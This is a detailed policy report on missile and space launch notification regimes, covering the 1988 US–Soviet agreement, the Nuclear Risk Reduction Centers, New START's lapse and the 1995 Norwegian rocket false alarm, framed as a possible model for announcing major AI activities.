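# Missile launch notification and transparency in outer space as models for announcing major AI activities

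## Why states announce missile and space launches in advance

Some governments notify others before launching missiles or space rockets so that foreign warning crews do not mistake a test for an attack. A notice states roughly what will fly, when, from where and in which direction. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange missile launch notices in 1988, the American announcement gave the agreement's aim as reducing "the risk of misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident" (Reagan Library, 1988). The practice has since spread. According to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), 145 states subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct, whose members tell each other about coming missile and space launches, while Russia and China have a bilateral arrangement, as do India and Pakistan.

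In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for artificial intelligence (AI) incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The agreement followed a proposal that Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described as a notification system for incidents that threaten national security. A further question is whether governments could announce major AI activities before they begin, as they announce launches.

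### How warning systems detect a launch

Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) take off from land and can fly more than 5,500 km, while submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) take off from underwater. Both burn their engines only for the first few minutes and coast the rest of the way. For current ICBMs, this boost phase lasts three to five minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). On a path from North Korea to the continental United States, the missile or its warhead then spends about 20 to 30 minutes in space, and the final descent through the atmosphere takes less than a minute.

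Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a missile's boost phase. The United States keeps six Space-Based Infrared System satellites in geostationary orbit and smaller ones in lower orbits. According to Reuters' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024), they can detect a launch anywhere on the planet in "seconds". The American Physical Society's slightly slower timings imply a first detection about 30 seconds after launch for a solid-fuel ICBM and about 45 seconds for a liquid-fuel one.

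Radar detects a missile later than heat sensors do, because a missile from another continent must rise above the horizon before a ground radar can detect it. The United States waits for both kinds of evidence when it can. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear command and communications describes this as "dual phenomenology", the use of two independent sources that rest on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Solar glare that causes a false alarm in a heat sensor, for example, should not register on radar.

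China is building the same two layers. A December 2025 Pentagon report, summarized by Erickson (2025), estimated that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command center within three to four minutes, with large ground radars to confirm the alert.

### Why a test, a space rocket and an attack look alike

An infrared sensor measures the brightness, position and movement of a rocket's plume. A test missile has the same engines as a missile fired in war, and its exhaust doesn't show whether the warhead is live. Space launch vehicles, the rockets that put satellites into orbit, are also large multistage machines, and engineers developed several of the early ones directly from ICBMs. A satellite launcher has to reach nearly 8 km per second to stay in orbit, while an ICBM's engines stop somewhat short of that speed so that the warhead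 falls back to Earth. This difference becomes clear only as the engines finish burning, several minutes into the flight.

Some of what crews do in those minutes is public. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, which newer rules may since have replaced. Crews first detect an event against background noise such as aurora, glare and known satellites. They then use features such as its location and compass direction to judge whether it threatens the United States or its allies. Finally, they pass the result to command centers. Each step produces some false reports, and according to the instruction, commanders can adjust the rate but can't reduce it to zero. They accept more false reports in exchange for speed when the threat is short-range missiles in a regional war, but apply a much stricter standard for nuclear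 attack on North America.

The same instruction has a separate class for launches that the crews already know about, which covers pre-planned American and Canadian launches and scheduled foreign launches from American or Canadian test ranges. The class includes a subclass for sounding rockets, which carry research instruments up and come down without entering orbit. A crew with the schedule can match the plume to an entry. A rival's launch is on the schedule only if the rival gives notice beforehand. But in 1995 a Norwegian sounding rocket set off an alarm in Russia even though Norway had given notice.

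### How few minutes a government has

A missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine close to the American coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on command of nuclear forces. An ICBM would take about 40 minutes to fly the roughly 11,000 km from North Korea to Boston. Submarines can also fire missiles on a flattened path, and Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* that these would arrive in about the time bombers need to escape their bases.

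If the United States wanted to strike back before an attack damaged its weapons or command system, officials would have to identify the launch, assess it, brief the president, obtain a decision and carry it out before impact. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of that time, a figure repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Russian leaders may have less. Postol (2022) estimated that radar would give them seven to eight minutes' warning of a submarine-launched ballistic missile, a quarter to a third of the warning American leaders would have.

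A government could absorb a nuclear strike and then retaliate with whatever survived. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that waiting would give the US president more time and reduce the chance of answering a false alarm, but would mean accepting a nuclear detonation at home. American planners did not rely on that option alone. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that under Carter and Reagan, the US nuclear war plan came to include options to launch on warning or while under attack. While such options exist, misreading a single rocket launch can have serious consequences.

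Advance notice lets other governments start interpreting a launch the day before, when they are under less time pressure. Crews must still check their sensor readings against the number of missiles, launch area, hours and direction given in the notice, because a government planning an attack could announce a test. A launch that matches its notice is much easier to judge harmless than an unexplained one.

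### Confidence-building, limits and verification

The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) defines confidence-building measures as "planned procedures" that states use to prevent fighting and escalation, ease military tension and build trust. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas (2024) traces the term's use in diplomacy to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntary measures such as giving notice of major military activities. The United States and the Soviet Union had already set up a hotline in 1963 and adopted rules on incidents at sea in 1972.

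UNODA's examples of confidence-building measures include advance notice of missile tests, but also inspections and restrictions on the number of weapons. In the narrower sense that suits launch notification, a confidence-building measure is a step states take to show each other what they are doing, to reduce fear and misreading, without limiting their weapons. A country that gives notice of every missile test may still run as many tests and build as many missiles as it likes, whereas a limit would cap the tests or the missiles. Verification means checking, by inspection, satellite or some other method, whether a state's declarations are true or its promises kept.

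Negotiators often combine the three. Under the 1999 Vienna Document on military activities in Europe, states gave notice of large exercises and accepted a limit on how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops could take place within three years. A duty to notify is a much weaker restraint than a cap, but Puscas adds that it does restrain states a little, since it discourages them from doing the same thing unannounced.

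Rivals can accept such measures because, according to UNODA, the parties need neither equal military strength nor a shared view of the security situation. They do both have to want to avoid escalation, so a notification rule can do little where one side sees an advantage in keeping the other nervous.

### Legally and politically binding commitments

A legally binding commitment is an obligation that a state accepts under international law, normally by concluding a treaty. Breaking it violates that law even if no court can hear the case. A politically binding commitment is a public promise by a government that other states cannot enforce as a treaty. A confidence-building measure can be legally binding, like the 1988 agreement, or politically binding, like the Hague Code.

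Voluntary arrangements still put some pressure on states to comply. Puscas reports that states which stopped complying met stern political reactions, especially when they dropped a decades-old practice without warning. But the damage is to their reputation, and a government already on bad terms with its partners may not mind that. For similar reasons, a number of states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have insisted that confidence-building measures must not replace a treaty, while others treat them as a worthwhile goal in themselves.

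### The seven parts of a notification rule

Legal status is one of seven things that the drafters of a notification rule have to settle, or leave open at some cost.

| Part | What it settles | Typical form for launches |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that obliges a state to send a notice | Launch of an ICBM, an SLBM or a space launch vehicle |
| Content | What the notice must state | Class of missile or rocket, launch window, launch area, direction or impact area |
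| Lead time | How long before the event the notice must arrive | At least 24 hours in the 1988 agreement |
| Channel | The route by which the notice travels | A permanently staffed center, a shared online platform, a diplomatic message |
| Recipients | Who receives it | One partner, all members of a code, or the states near the flight path |
| Legal status | How firmly the state has committed itself | Legally binding, politically binding, or a courtesy with no promise behind it |
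| Means of noticing a missing or false notice | How others find out that a state stayed silent or misinformed them | Infrared satellites and radars |

The usefulness of a notice depends largely on the width of its launch window, the span of hours or days in which the launch may take place. Launching states want a wide window because weather and technical faults delay rockets, but a notice that covers a whole month would fit almost any launch in that month. An early notice gives foreign ministries time to pass it on to warning crews, but its date is less certain. Vague rules also cause problems. According to nonproliferation.eu, the Hague Code sets no clear deadline and does not firmly define which missiles and rockets require notice, so two members can behave quite differently and both consider themselves in compliance.

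Drafters of confidence-building measures tend to neglect how others will confirm that a state has complied. In a 2013 report that Puscas draws on, UN experts on outer space proposed asking who, what, why, when and how about any such measure, first about carrying it out and then about confirming that a state has done so. Launches are unusually easy to confirm. Satellites can detect a large rocket's plume within about a minute, so the states that own these satellites will know about a launch even if it was not announced. States without them have to rely on what others choose to share.

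### Public warnings to ships and aircraft

Rockets drop spent stages, and test warheads usually come down in the ocean. Launching states therefore also issue public warnings, under rules unrelated to nuclear risk. Pilots and airlines receive a NOTAM, a notice about a hazard or a change in conditions that flight crews need to know about in time. Ships receive navigational warnings. Rules published on puc.overheid.nl, a Dutch government site, define these as broadcast messages containing urgent information relevant to safe navigation. Coordinators issue them for large sea areas called NAVAREAs.

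ICAO's *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance for Space Object Launch and Re-entry Activities Coordination* (2026), from the UN's civil aviation agency, sets out a timetable for warning aircraft about both ballistic and space launches. The launching state's air traffic authority should contact its counterparts at least ten days ahead, and ideally fourteen. A NOTAM (a notice to pilots) with the tentative window should appear at least seven days ahead, and one with the definitive window at least 24 hours before it opens. Each gives the time of day, the length of the window and the latitude and longitude of the danger area's corners, with a safety margin. CANSO's *Considerations for Managing Space Operations* (2026), from an association of air traffic service providers, notes that the shape, duration and location of that area are specific to each launch.

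These lead times are longer than the 24 hours of the 1988 agreement, and the coordinates are precise. Analysts can often work out a rocket's likely path from a string of closed areas. But a NOTAM is meant to tell pilots where and when not to fly, and ICAO's list of items does not include the class of missile or its direction of flight. The notice goes to air traffic offices and flight crews, and the procedure does not ensure that an officer at a foreign missile warning center reads it or has someone to call about it. In a joint statement on launch notices in August 2026, 41 states asked for at least 24 hours' notice to affected states, including the generic class and planned direction, and separately mentioned adequate notice to airmen.

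Not every state issues the public warnings. The launching state is responsible for them, although ICAO will pass on a warning for a government that lacks working relations with its neighbors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has warned airlines that North Korea often fires missiles without a NOTAM or other adequate notice, and that some have landed beyond the area the FAA had closed to American carriers.

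## The 1988 US–Soviet agreement on missile launch notification

Before 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union had only partial rules for telling each other about missile tests. One rule, in their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, required each side to warn ships and aircraft publicly of anything it did on the high seas that endangered navigation or flight, including dropping a test warhead. But the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out in a history of the 1988 agreement that such warnings do not have to identify the hazard.

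The other rules had different gaps. A 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war required notice only of launches that would go beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other party. SALT II, an arms control treaty that never entered into force, would have covered multiple ICBM launches and single launches that went beyond national territory, but not SLBM launches. None of these rules would have required the Soviet Union to notify the United States of a single ICBM fired from the west of the country to the Kura test range, on the Kamchatka peninsula in the far east, because the missile would not have left Soviet territory.

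### From START clause to separate agreement

In 1982 President Reagan proposed that each side give notice of every ICBM and SLBM launch. The proposal was one of several confidence-building measures that the United States brought to the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which aimed mainly to cut the two nuclear arsenals. Both delegations drafted notification procedures, found them similar, and included them in the joint draft treaty.

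By May 1988 the treaty was still unfinished and a summit in Moscow was close. According to the Reagan Library, the United States suggested at a foreign ministers' meeting in Geneva in mid-May that the two sides take the clause out of the treaty and agree on it at once. The American START negotiator then handed over a draft. On Sunday, May 29, the Soviet side accepted the idea and replied with a very similar draft. Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the finished text on Tuesday, May 31.

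The two governments did not sign the START treaty itself until 1991. Before agreeing to cut its arsenal, each side has to work out how every limit would affect its own forces and how to detect cheating by the other. The launch clause required no such limits and left both sides free to test as often as before. Both also had the same reasons to launch, which the White House listed at the time as testing, training and keeping the missiles reliable, so neither was giving up more than the other. The timing suggests that the two governments also wanted an agreement to sign at the summit, since START was not ready.

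### What the text requires

The *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988) has a preamble and six short articles. Article I applies to "any launch of a strategic ballistic missile", meaning an ICBM or an SLBM. The word "any" closes the earlier gaps by including launches regardless of whether the missile crosses a border or which way it flies. The article does not mention space launch vehicles or shorter-range missiles. The launching side must give the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours in advance. It must send this information through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the two offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange such messages.

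Under Article II, a notice is valid for four days, counting from the launch date it gives. If the launching side postpones the launch within those four days, or cancels it, it doesn't have to send another notice. This saves it from reporting every weather delay, but the other side's crews may keep expecting a missile after the launch has been cancelled.

Article III sets out how precise the locations must be:

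- For a launch from land, the notice gives the area from which the missile will fly. In an annotated copy of the *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, a commentator adds that the name of the test range would be enough.
- For a launch from a submarine, it gives either a body of water, such as a sea or bay, or a quadrant of the ocean, which the article describes as a 90-degree sector covering about a quarter of the ocean's area.
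- For every launch, it gives the coordinates of the area where the reentry vehicles (the parts that carry the warheads back through the atmosphere) will come down. The sender can list the corners of the area or give the center and radius of a circle.

The rule for submarines is loose because a missile submarine survives by staying hidden. A quarter of the Pacific is roughly 40 million square kilometers, about four times the area of the United States, so the notice is almost no help in finding the submarine. The launching side chooses the size of the impact area, so it could draw a very wide circle and still comply, even though this part of the notice looks much more exact.

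Under the remaining articles, the parties consult "as mutually agreed" on how the agreement is working and on possible amendments. The agreement does not change their obligations under other agreements. It took effect on the day it was signed and has no end date, but either party can leave with 12 months' written notice.

A notice can comply with the agreement without giving the type of missile, the hour of launch or the number of warheads. The agreement also does not provide for inspections, penalties or any special procedure for a missed notice. A government that detects an unannounced launch can raise it in consultations, if the other side agrees to hold them.

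### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Eight months earlier, on September 15, 1987, Shultz and Shevardnadze had signed the agreement that created the centers. Each government runs a center in its own capital and decides how to staff it. The American center is part of the State Department, and the Russian one is part of the Ministry of Defense. Friedersdorf (1988), the US representative at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, circulated the agreement and its two protocols there with a *Letter dated 8 March 1988*.

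At first the centers were required to carry only two kinds of message, the launch notices due under the 1971 and 1972 agreements. The two governments could agree to add other kinds, as they did in the 1988 launch agreement. Each could also choose to send other messages as a sign of good will. Representatives of the centers were to meet at least once a year.

The second protocol specifies the equipment in detail. The centers exchanged faxes at 4,800 bits per second over two satellite circuits, one on the Western-led INTELSAT system and one on the Soviet STATSIONAR system. Both ends used machines of the same make and model. The two governments copied the equipment and maintenance routines of the existing hotline between their leaders. The United States supplied the hardware, and the Soviet Union paid for its share. A device encrypted each message by combining it with random data from a floppy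 disk, and each country's embassy delivered the keying material to the other side. Operators could also type messages to each other over the same link, using terminals with Latin and Cyrillic keyboards, to coordinate a fax before sending it.

Suppose the US Air Force was planning to test an ICBM from California. Its planners would set the date and the target area and pass them up through the Defense Department to the center at the State Department. The staff there would write the notice in English, because the protocol has each side write in its own language. They would encrypt it and fax it to Moscow, where the Soviet center would decrypt and translate it and forward it to the officers in charge of missile warning. The agreements cover only the transmission between the two centers. Each government arranges how the details reach its center before sending and how its center passes incoming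 notices to a warning crew.

Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko said in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) that missile-warning crews who have received notice of a launch can follow the missile "in tracking mode".

The centers also handle notices under the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, in force since January 1990. Each side gives the other at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year that involves heavy bombers. This agreement has the same unlimited duration and 12-month exit clause as the 1988 agreement.

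### An invented notice

Suppose Russia plans to fire an ICBM from Plesetsk, in the northwest of the country, to the Kura range at 9:00 a.m. Moscow time on June 10, 2027. The details below are made up but would satisfy the agreement.

| Item | Rule | Invented notice |
|---|---|---|
| Time of sending | At least 24 hours before the launch | 3:00 p.m. on June 8, 2027 |
| Planned date | The date is enough | June 10, 2027 |
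| Launch area | The area, for a launch from land | Plesetsk test range |
| Impact area | Corner coordinates, or the center and radius of a circle | Circle of 30 km radius around 57°20′ N, 161°50′ E |
| Validity | Four days from the date given (not a field in the message) | Through June 13, if June 10 counts as the first day |

Moscow would have to send this notice by 9:00 a.m. on June 9. If a fault delayed the launch until June 12, Moscow would not have to send anything more. If the repair took until June 16, Moscow would have to send a new notice at least 24 hours before the launch. If the missile were on a submarine north of Norway, Moscow could give the launch area as "Barents Sea" but would still have to give coordinates for the impact area.

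On June 10 an American infrared satellite detects a plume at Plesetsk. The crew can check the place and date against the notice. The notice need not state the missile's expected direction, but the crew can work it out by drawing a line from the launch area to the impact area. A second missile launched from Plesetsk an hour later would also need notice, and a missile heading north over the Arctic would not match the one already given.

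### The suspension of New START

The START treaty of 1991 built on the 1988 procedure. According to FAS, it required notice of every flight test of an ICBM or SLBM, including missiles that carried objects into the upper atmosphere or space. The notice also had to include the frequencies and type of modulation used for the missile's telemetry (the measurements it radios to the ground in flight) and whether the testers would encrypt the data.

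New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required inspections and regular data exchanges. Korotchenko says the treaty also required the launch notices of those years. The 1988 agreement, which was in force throughout, was a second legal basis for them.

This became important on February 21, 2023, when President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The Foreign Ministry promised the same day that Russia would keep to the treaty's numerical limits and continue to exchange ICBM and SLBM launch notices under the 1988 agreement, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a site run by the analyst Pavel Podvig. A day later, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told the state news agency TASS and other reporters that these two commitments were for the moment "enough to ensure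 predictability".

Five weeks later, on March 29, Ryabkov announced the suspension of "all forms of notifications, all data exchange, all inspection activities", as the Arms Control Association reported. News agencies took this to include notices of missile tests. The next day, according to ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* (2023), Ryabkov said that Russia would keep giving the United States advance notice of tests. This may have been more a correction than a change of policy, since his first remark ended by referring to work "under the treaty", meaning New START. That treaty had its own long list of notifications, including some about the status and location of missiles, and these did stop.

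TASS reported on March 30 that Russia would send the launch notices "on a voluntary basis". The 1988 agreement obliges each party to send them, and a party that gives written notice of withdrawal remains bound for another year.

The closest thing to an open dispute over missing notices also comes from remarks made that day. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Safak reported that Ryabkov accused the United States of violating New START by refusing to notify Russia of missile launches. This is weak evidence that the United States ever failed to send a notice due under the 1988 agreement, because the accusation concerned New START and the newspaper may have garbled a complaint about other information that the United States had begun to withhold.

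When the United States retaliated, it made the same distinction between measures to suspend and measures to keep. From June 1, 2023, it withheld notifications about the status and location of its missiles and launchers, refused inspections on its territory and stopped sharing telemetry. It continued to notify Russia of ballistic missile launches and major nuclear exercises, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. Ryabkov acknowledged this a little grudgingly, noting the American intention "at least in words" to keep fulfilling the 1988 agreement, and said that Russia would do likewise, China Daily reported.

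### After New START expired

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Putin had offered to observe its central limits for another year and that the United States never formally replied. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. But on February 17 Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw denied that the two countries had any informal deal to do so, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. On February 6 Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno had explained the American position to the Conference on Disarmament in a speech that the US delegation circulated as a *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026*. He called February 5 "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint" and did not mention launch notices.

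Both countries appear to have kept sending launch notices. When 41 states jointly appealed for such notices in August 2026, the Russian Foreign Ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unfounded and said it was not meant for Russia. According to Life.ru's *МИД России назвал несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), the ministry said that Russia belongs to the Hague Code and exchanges notices with Washington and others under bilateral agreements. Commenting on the same appeal, nonproliferation.eu wrote that the United States and Russia "have been fulfilling" the 1988 agreement.

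The ministry had an interest in presenting Russia as compliant, and nonproliferation.eu gave no dates. Still, Russia had launches to announce in this period, including a Sarmat ICBM in May and a Yars ICBM in late August. In the joint appeal, whose text Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, the sponsors complained that recent tests in the Pacific had departed from the "standard practices adopted by most states". The American sponsors made no such complaint about Russia in the appeal. The request resembles the 1988 rule, except that it adds the missile's general class and asks for its direction instead of an impact area.

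The 1987 protocol makes the centers' messages confidential unless both sides agree otherwise, so outsiders cannot count the notices each side has sent or check whether any arrived late. Such a count would be better evidence than officials' assurances.

### Why the agreement has lasted

The simplest explanation is that giving notice takes very little extra work. Test planners already have to choose a date and an impact area and warn aircraft and ships. The centers already exist and handle other messages. A government that stopped giving notice would save almost nothing and would make its own tests more dangerous to itself.

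Both sides also benefit, because each tests long-range missiles and has warning crews who must interpret the other's tests. If Postol is right in estimating that Russian leaders would have much less warning of a submarine attack than American leaders would, they have more reason to value a notice that arrives the day before a launch.

Another explanation is that the notices reveal few secrets. Events in 2023 fit this quite well. The two governments stopped sharing telemetry, which helps an adversary understand how a missile performs, and data on status and location, which help it keep track of the force. They kept giving notice of launches, which the other side's satellites would detect anyway. That also makes the promise to give notice easier to trust.

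But the same events have a legal explanation. The exchanges that stopped were all part of New START, while separate agreements covered the notices of launches and major exercises. If the 1988 negotiators had left the launch clause in START, it would have depended on that treaty and had to be renegotiated each time the treaty was replaced. Legal form doesn't explain everything, because Russia also chose to keep New START's numerical limits after suspending the treaty. It was evidently considering the content of each commitment too. Still, the duty to announce launches remained legally binding after the numerical limits expired in February 2026.

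A more skeptical view is that the agreement has lasted because it matters little. Public warnings about Russian tests offer some support for this. Podvig (2026), in *Attempted test launch, probably of Avangard, from Dombarovskiy*, reconstructed a test that Russia seems to have prepared for September 3–5, 2026, and then canceled. Warnings to pilots covered the launch site at Dombarovskiy in the southern Urals, the areas where spent stages would fall, and the Kura range. Local newspapers warned residents of three districts and gave September 3 as the date, with September 4 in reserve. The closed area at Dombarovskiy included the silo used to test the Avangard hypersonic glider in 2018 but not the one used for the Sarmat missile, so Podvig concluded that the test was probably of an Avangard. An outsider could thus learn the date, launch site and impact area, which are the three things the 1988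 agreement requires, and make a good guess at the weapon.

Podvig published this analysis on September 7, after the window had closed, and it required a specialist's knowledge of individual silos. An intelligence agency could do the same work sooner, but its conclusion would still be an inference, whereas a notice under the agreement is the other government's statement that it intends to launch a strategic missile. The public warnings are also less dependable, because governments have not promised a rival's warning staff that the warnings will take a particular form.

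No one knows how often such a notice has made a difference, because when one prevents a false alarm, the only trace is a routine track on a screen. When relations are calm and a single missile is flying toward a familiar range, American or Russian officers would probably reach the right conclusion without a notice. The case for the agreement is that a notice could help during a crisis, when a crew sees a launch and its commanders are inclined to suspect the worst. Even then, the notice helps only if it has reached that crew, and the 1988 agreement requires only that it reach the other side's center.

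## The 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm and the unbuilt US–Russian data centre

On January 25, 1995, a Russian radar crew detected a scientific rocket that Norway had announced five weeks earlier. Nobody had told the crew to expect it, and they raised an alarm. Russia has never released an official account of that day. Outsiders rely on interviews, memoirs and press reports, and they know less about how the alarm was handled at each higher level of command.

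### What Norway announced

On December 21, 1994, Norway's Foreign Ministry sent a note to the embassies in Oslo about a research campaign at the Andøya Rocket Range, on an island off the country's northwest coast. The range planned to launch three rockets between January 15 and February 10, from 5 a.m. to noon local time, on any day when conditions suited the scientists. Two were small weather rockets, and the third was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage rocket built to study the northern lights.

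The note listed the areas where each stage would fall. The last area was centered less than 500 km from the North Pole, so a careful reader could work out that the rocket would fly north, away from Russia. But the note did not give the rocket's size or the height it would reach. It ended with a request for the embassies to inform their national authorities and a statement that no reply was necessary.

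Norway also used the public channels for aircraft and ships. Higgins, in *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, describes a NOTAM and, on launch day, radio announcements telling ships the exact time and place, with the same details going to regional air traffic control. The note to governments, by contrast, covered 27 possible mornings. A Russian scientist was among the visitors at the range on the day of the launch.

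The 1988 agreement did not apply because the rocket was not an American or Russian strategic missile. The note had to go through ordinary diplomatic channels, from the Russian embassy in Oslo to the Foreign Ministry in Moscow, then to the military and finally to the radar crews. According to a *Washington Post* article by David Hoffman, which Senator Roberts had printed in the Congressional Record (*NATO Expansion*, 1998), earlier Norwegian notices had reached the crews. This one did not, and the commander of Russia's radar forces said afterward, "We were not informed."

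An unnamed Russian general blamed the Foreign Ministry. He said officials took the note's mention of seagoing traffic literally and told sailors but not the military. It is also possible that a military office registered the note but paid it little attention. Norway had launched about 600 research rockets since 1962 without trouble, and nothing in the note indicated that this one was much larger than the earlier ones.

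### What the radar showed

The rocket lifted off at 9:24 a.m. Moscow time and soon came into view of the early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula. The radar's resolution was poor, so the crew could determine little more than height and speed. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, compared the rocket's flight with that of the Trident, an American submarine-launched missile, and found an unlucky series of resemblances:

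- The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to see them. The third burned out below the radar's horizon, but momentum carried it into view, where it trailed the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would.
- The fourth stage then climbed with roughly the speed and height of a Trident burning its second stage.
- The rocket shed its nose cone at about the height and speed at which a Trident does.

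The rocket's path crossed the route that American ICBMs would take to Moscow, and the Russian military thought an attack might open with a single high-altitude nuclear explosion to blind its radars. The launch could therefore look like the start of a war, even though it was only one rocket and it was flying away from Russia.

Nikolai Devyanin, chief designer of the Russian president's nuclear briefcase, told Hoffman that the crew feared a reprimand for sending a false alarm, but also remembered the 1987 scandal, when a German flew a small plane through Soviet air defenses and landed in Red Square. A real missile could have hit the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula within five or six minutes. The crew reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, and the general on duty passed the report up for much the same reasons. In Devyanin's account, the alert then set off the briefcases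 of President Boris Yeltsin, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, and the three men conferred by telephone as they followed the flight.

The alert reportedly lasted about ten minutes, until the rocket was near its highest point and the military could see that it posed no threat. The payload fell into the Arctic Ocean as planned. That afternoon the Interfax news agency reported that Russia had shot the rocket down, but withdrew the story within about an hour. The two governments later closed the matter as a "misunderstanding".

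### How dangerous was it?

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the episode "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Wright (2015) wrote in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* that it led Russia to prepare a nuclear attack on the United States. Joseph Cirincione wrote in a 2013 book that he believed senior officers had told Yeltsin he had to launch.

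Most of the evidence for Yeltsin's part in the alarm comes from Yeltsin himself. The next day he said that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time, contacted his defense minister and generals, and followed the rocket "from beginning to end", according to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile*. Devyanin, who knew the equipment better than almost anyone, supports his account. Former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress in 1996 that the Russians had gone on "some sort of" alert, though not a full strategic one.

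Yeltsin had reason to exaggerate, because the army was doing badly in Chechnya and he used the incident to praise its alertness. He also described the rocket as small and hard to spot, although it weighed about six tons and carried transmitters whose signals anyone could pick up. Accounts collected in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) suggest that the troops who ran the warning system had a motive too, because they were trying to avoid a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces and a dramatic alarm made them look indispensable.

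Pavel Podvig has become more skeptical of Yeltsin's role. His 2000 article with Forden and Postol said that Yeltsin took a direct part in assessing the alarm. But Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, concludes that Yeltsin probably did not use the briefcase that day. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that he did, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to him a day later. Podvig's source for the demonstration is a 2014 message from Bruce Blair, an American specialist on Russian nuclear command. Yet Blair had earlier given the dramatic version in an interview for PBS's *Russian Roulette*, saying that the General Staff's war room activated all three briefcases.

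Podvig also argues that the briefcase cannot fire missiles. It can send a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible for a later launch order to reach the forces. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil before anyone gave that order. No account of 1995 has Yeltsin sending even the preliminary command, and Podvig rated the danger of the incident at about three out of ten. Hoffman, by contrast, wrote that Russia still planned for launch on warning. If he was right, the alarm was closer to a real decision than Podvig allows, though one missile would still have been weak grounds for launching a nuclear war.

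Russia also had satellites watching the American ICBM fields, and Forden and colleagues infer that they showed no launches. But the satellites could not detect Trident missiles launched from the ocean, which may explain why the military kept following the rocket for so long.

A Russian nuclear launch that morning therefore looks very unlikely. But the alarm came when relations between Moscow and Washington were fairly good. Postol told Hoffman that the episode showed people were on high alert when there was no crisis, and that one could imagine what they would be like during one. Podvig, too, accepts that the alarm reached some command center in Moscow, which probably wouldn't have happened if a notice had reached the radar crew.

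### After the alarm

Norway had done its part by notifying Russia, but the Russian government failed to pass the information to its warning crews. Because Norway had not asked for a reply, it could not tell from Moscow's silence whether the crews had been informed. Asking the Russian military for confirmation would have revealed the failure. A second message on launch day to an officer at the warning center would also have revealed it, and would have given the officer one time to watch for instead of 27 mornings.

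Norway changed its notification procedures after the incident, according to Podvig. The best evidence of improvement on the Russian side comes from another Norwegian research launch in January 1999. Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time* (1999) reports that the Strategic Missile Force calmly announced that its sensors had detected the rocket and confirmed it was no threat. The article credits better communication between the foreign and defense ministries and suggests that the warning computers had improved too. After 1995, Russian officials were also likely to read any notice from Andøya much more carefully. One uneventful launch cannot show which of these explains the calm response.

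In *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War*, published by PONARS Eurasia, the former Soviet and Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov proposed a more general remedy, an international regime for certain types of civilian launches. The United States and Russia were soon discussing an even broader arrangement.

### The Joint Data Exchange Center

On September 2, 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced in Moscow that their countries would share information from their early-warning systems. They also raised the possibility of a launch notification system that other states could join. The United States was interested partly because Russia's sensors were deteriorating. By 2000 Russia had lost an important radar in Latvia, and Forden and colleagues cited a US government estimate that Russian satellites could watch the American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day.

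The two militaries tried out the idea at the turn of the millennium, when they feared that computers might mishandle the date change and produce false warnings. American and Russian officers watched for launches together at a temporary center in Colorado. On June 4, 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin signed a memorandum to create a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, staffed by both countries. The White House's *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000) includes preventing "a missile launch caused by such false warning" among the center's purposes.

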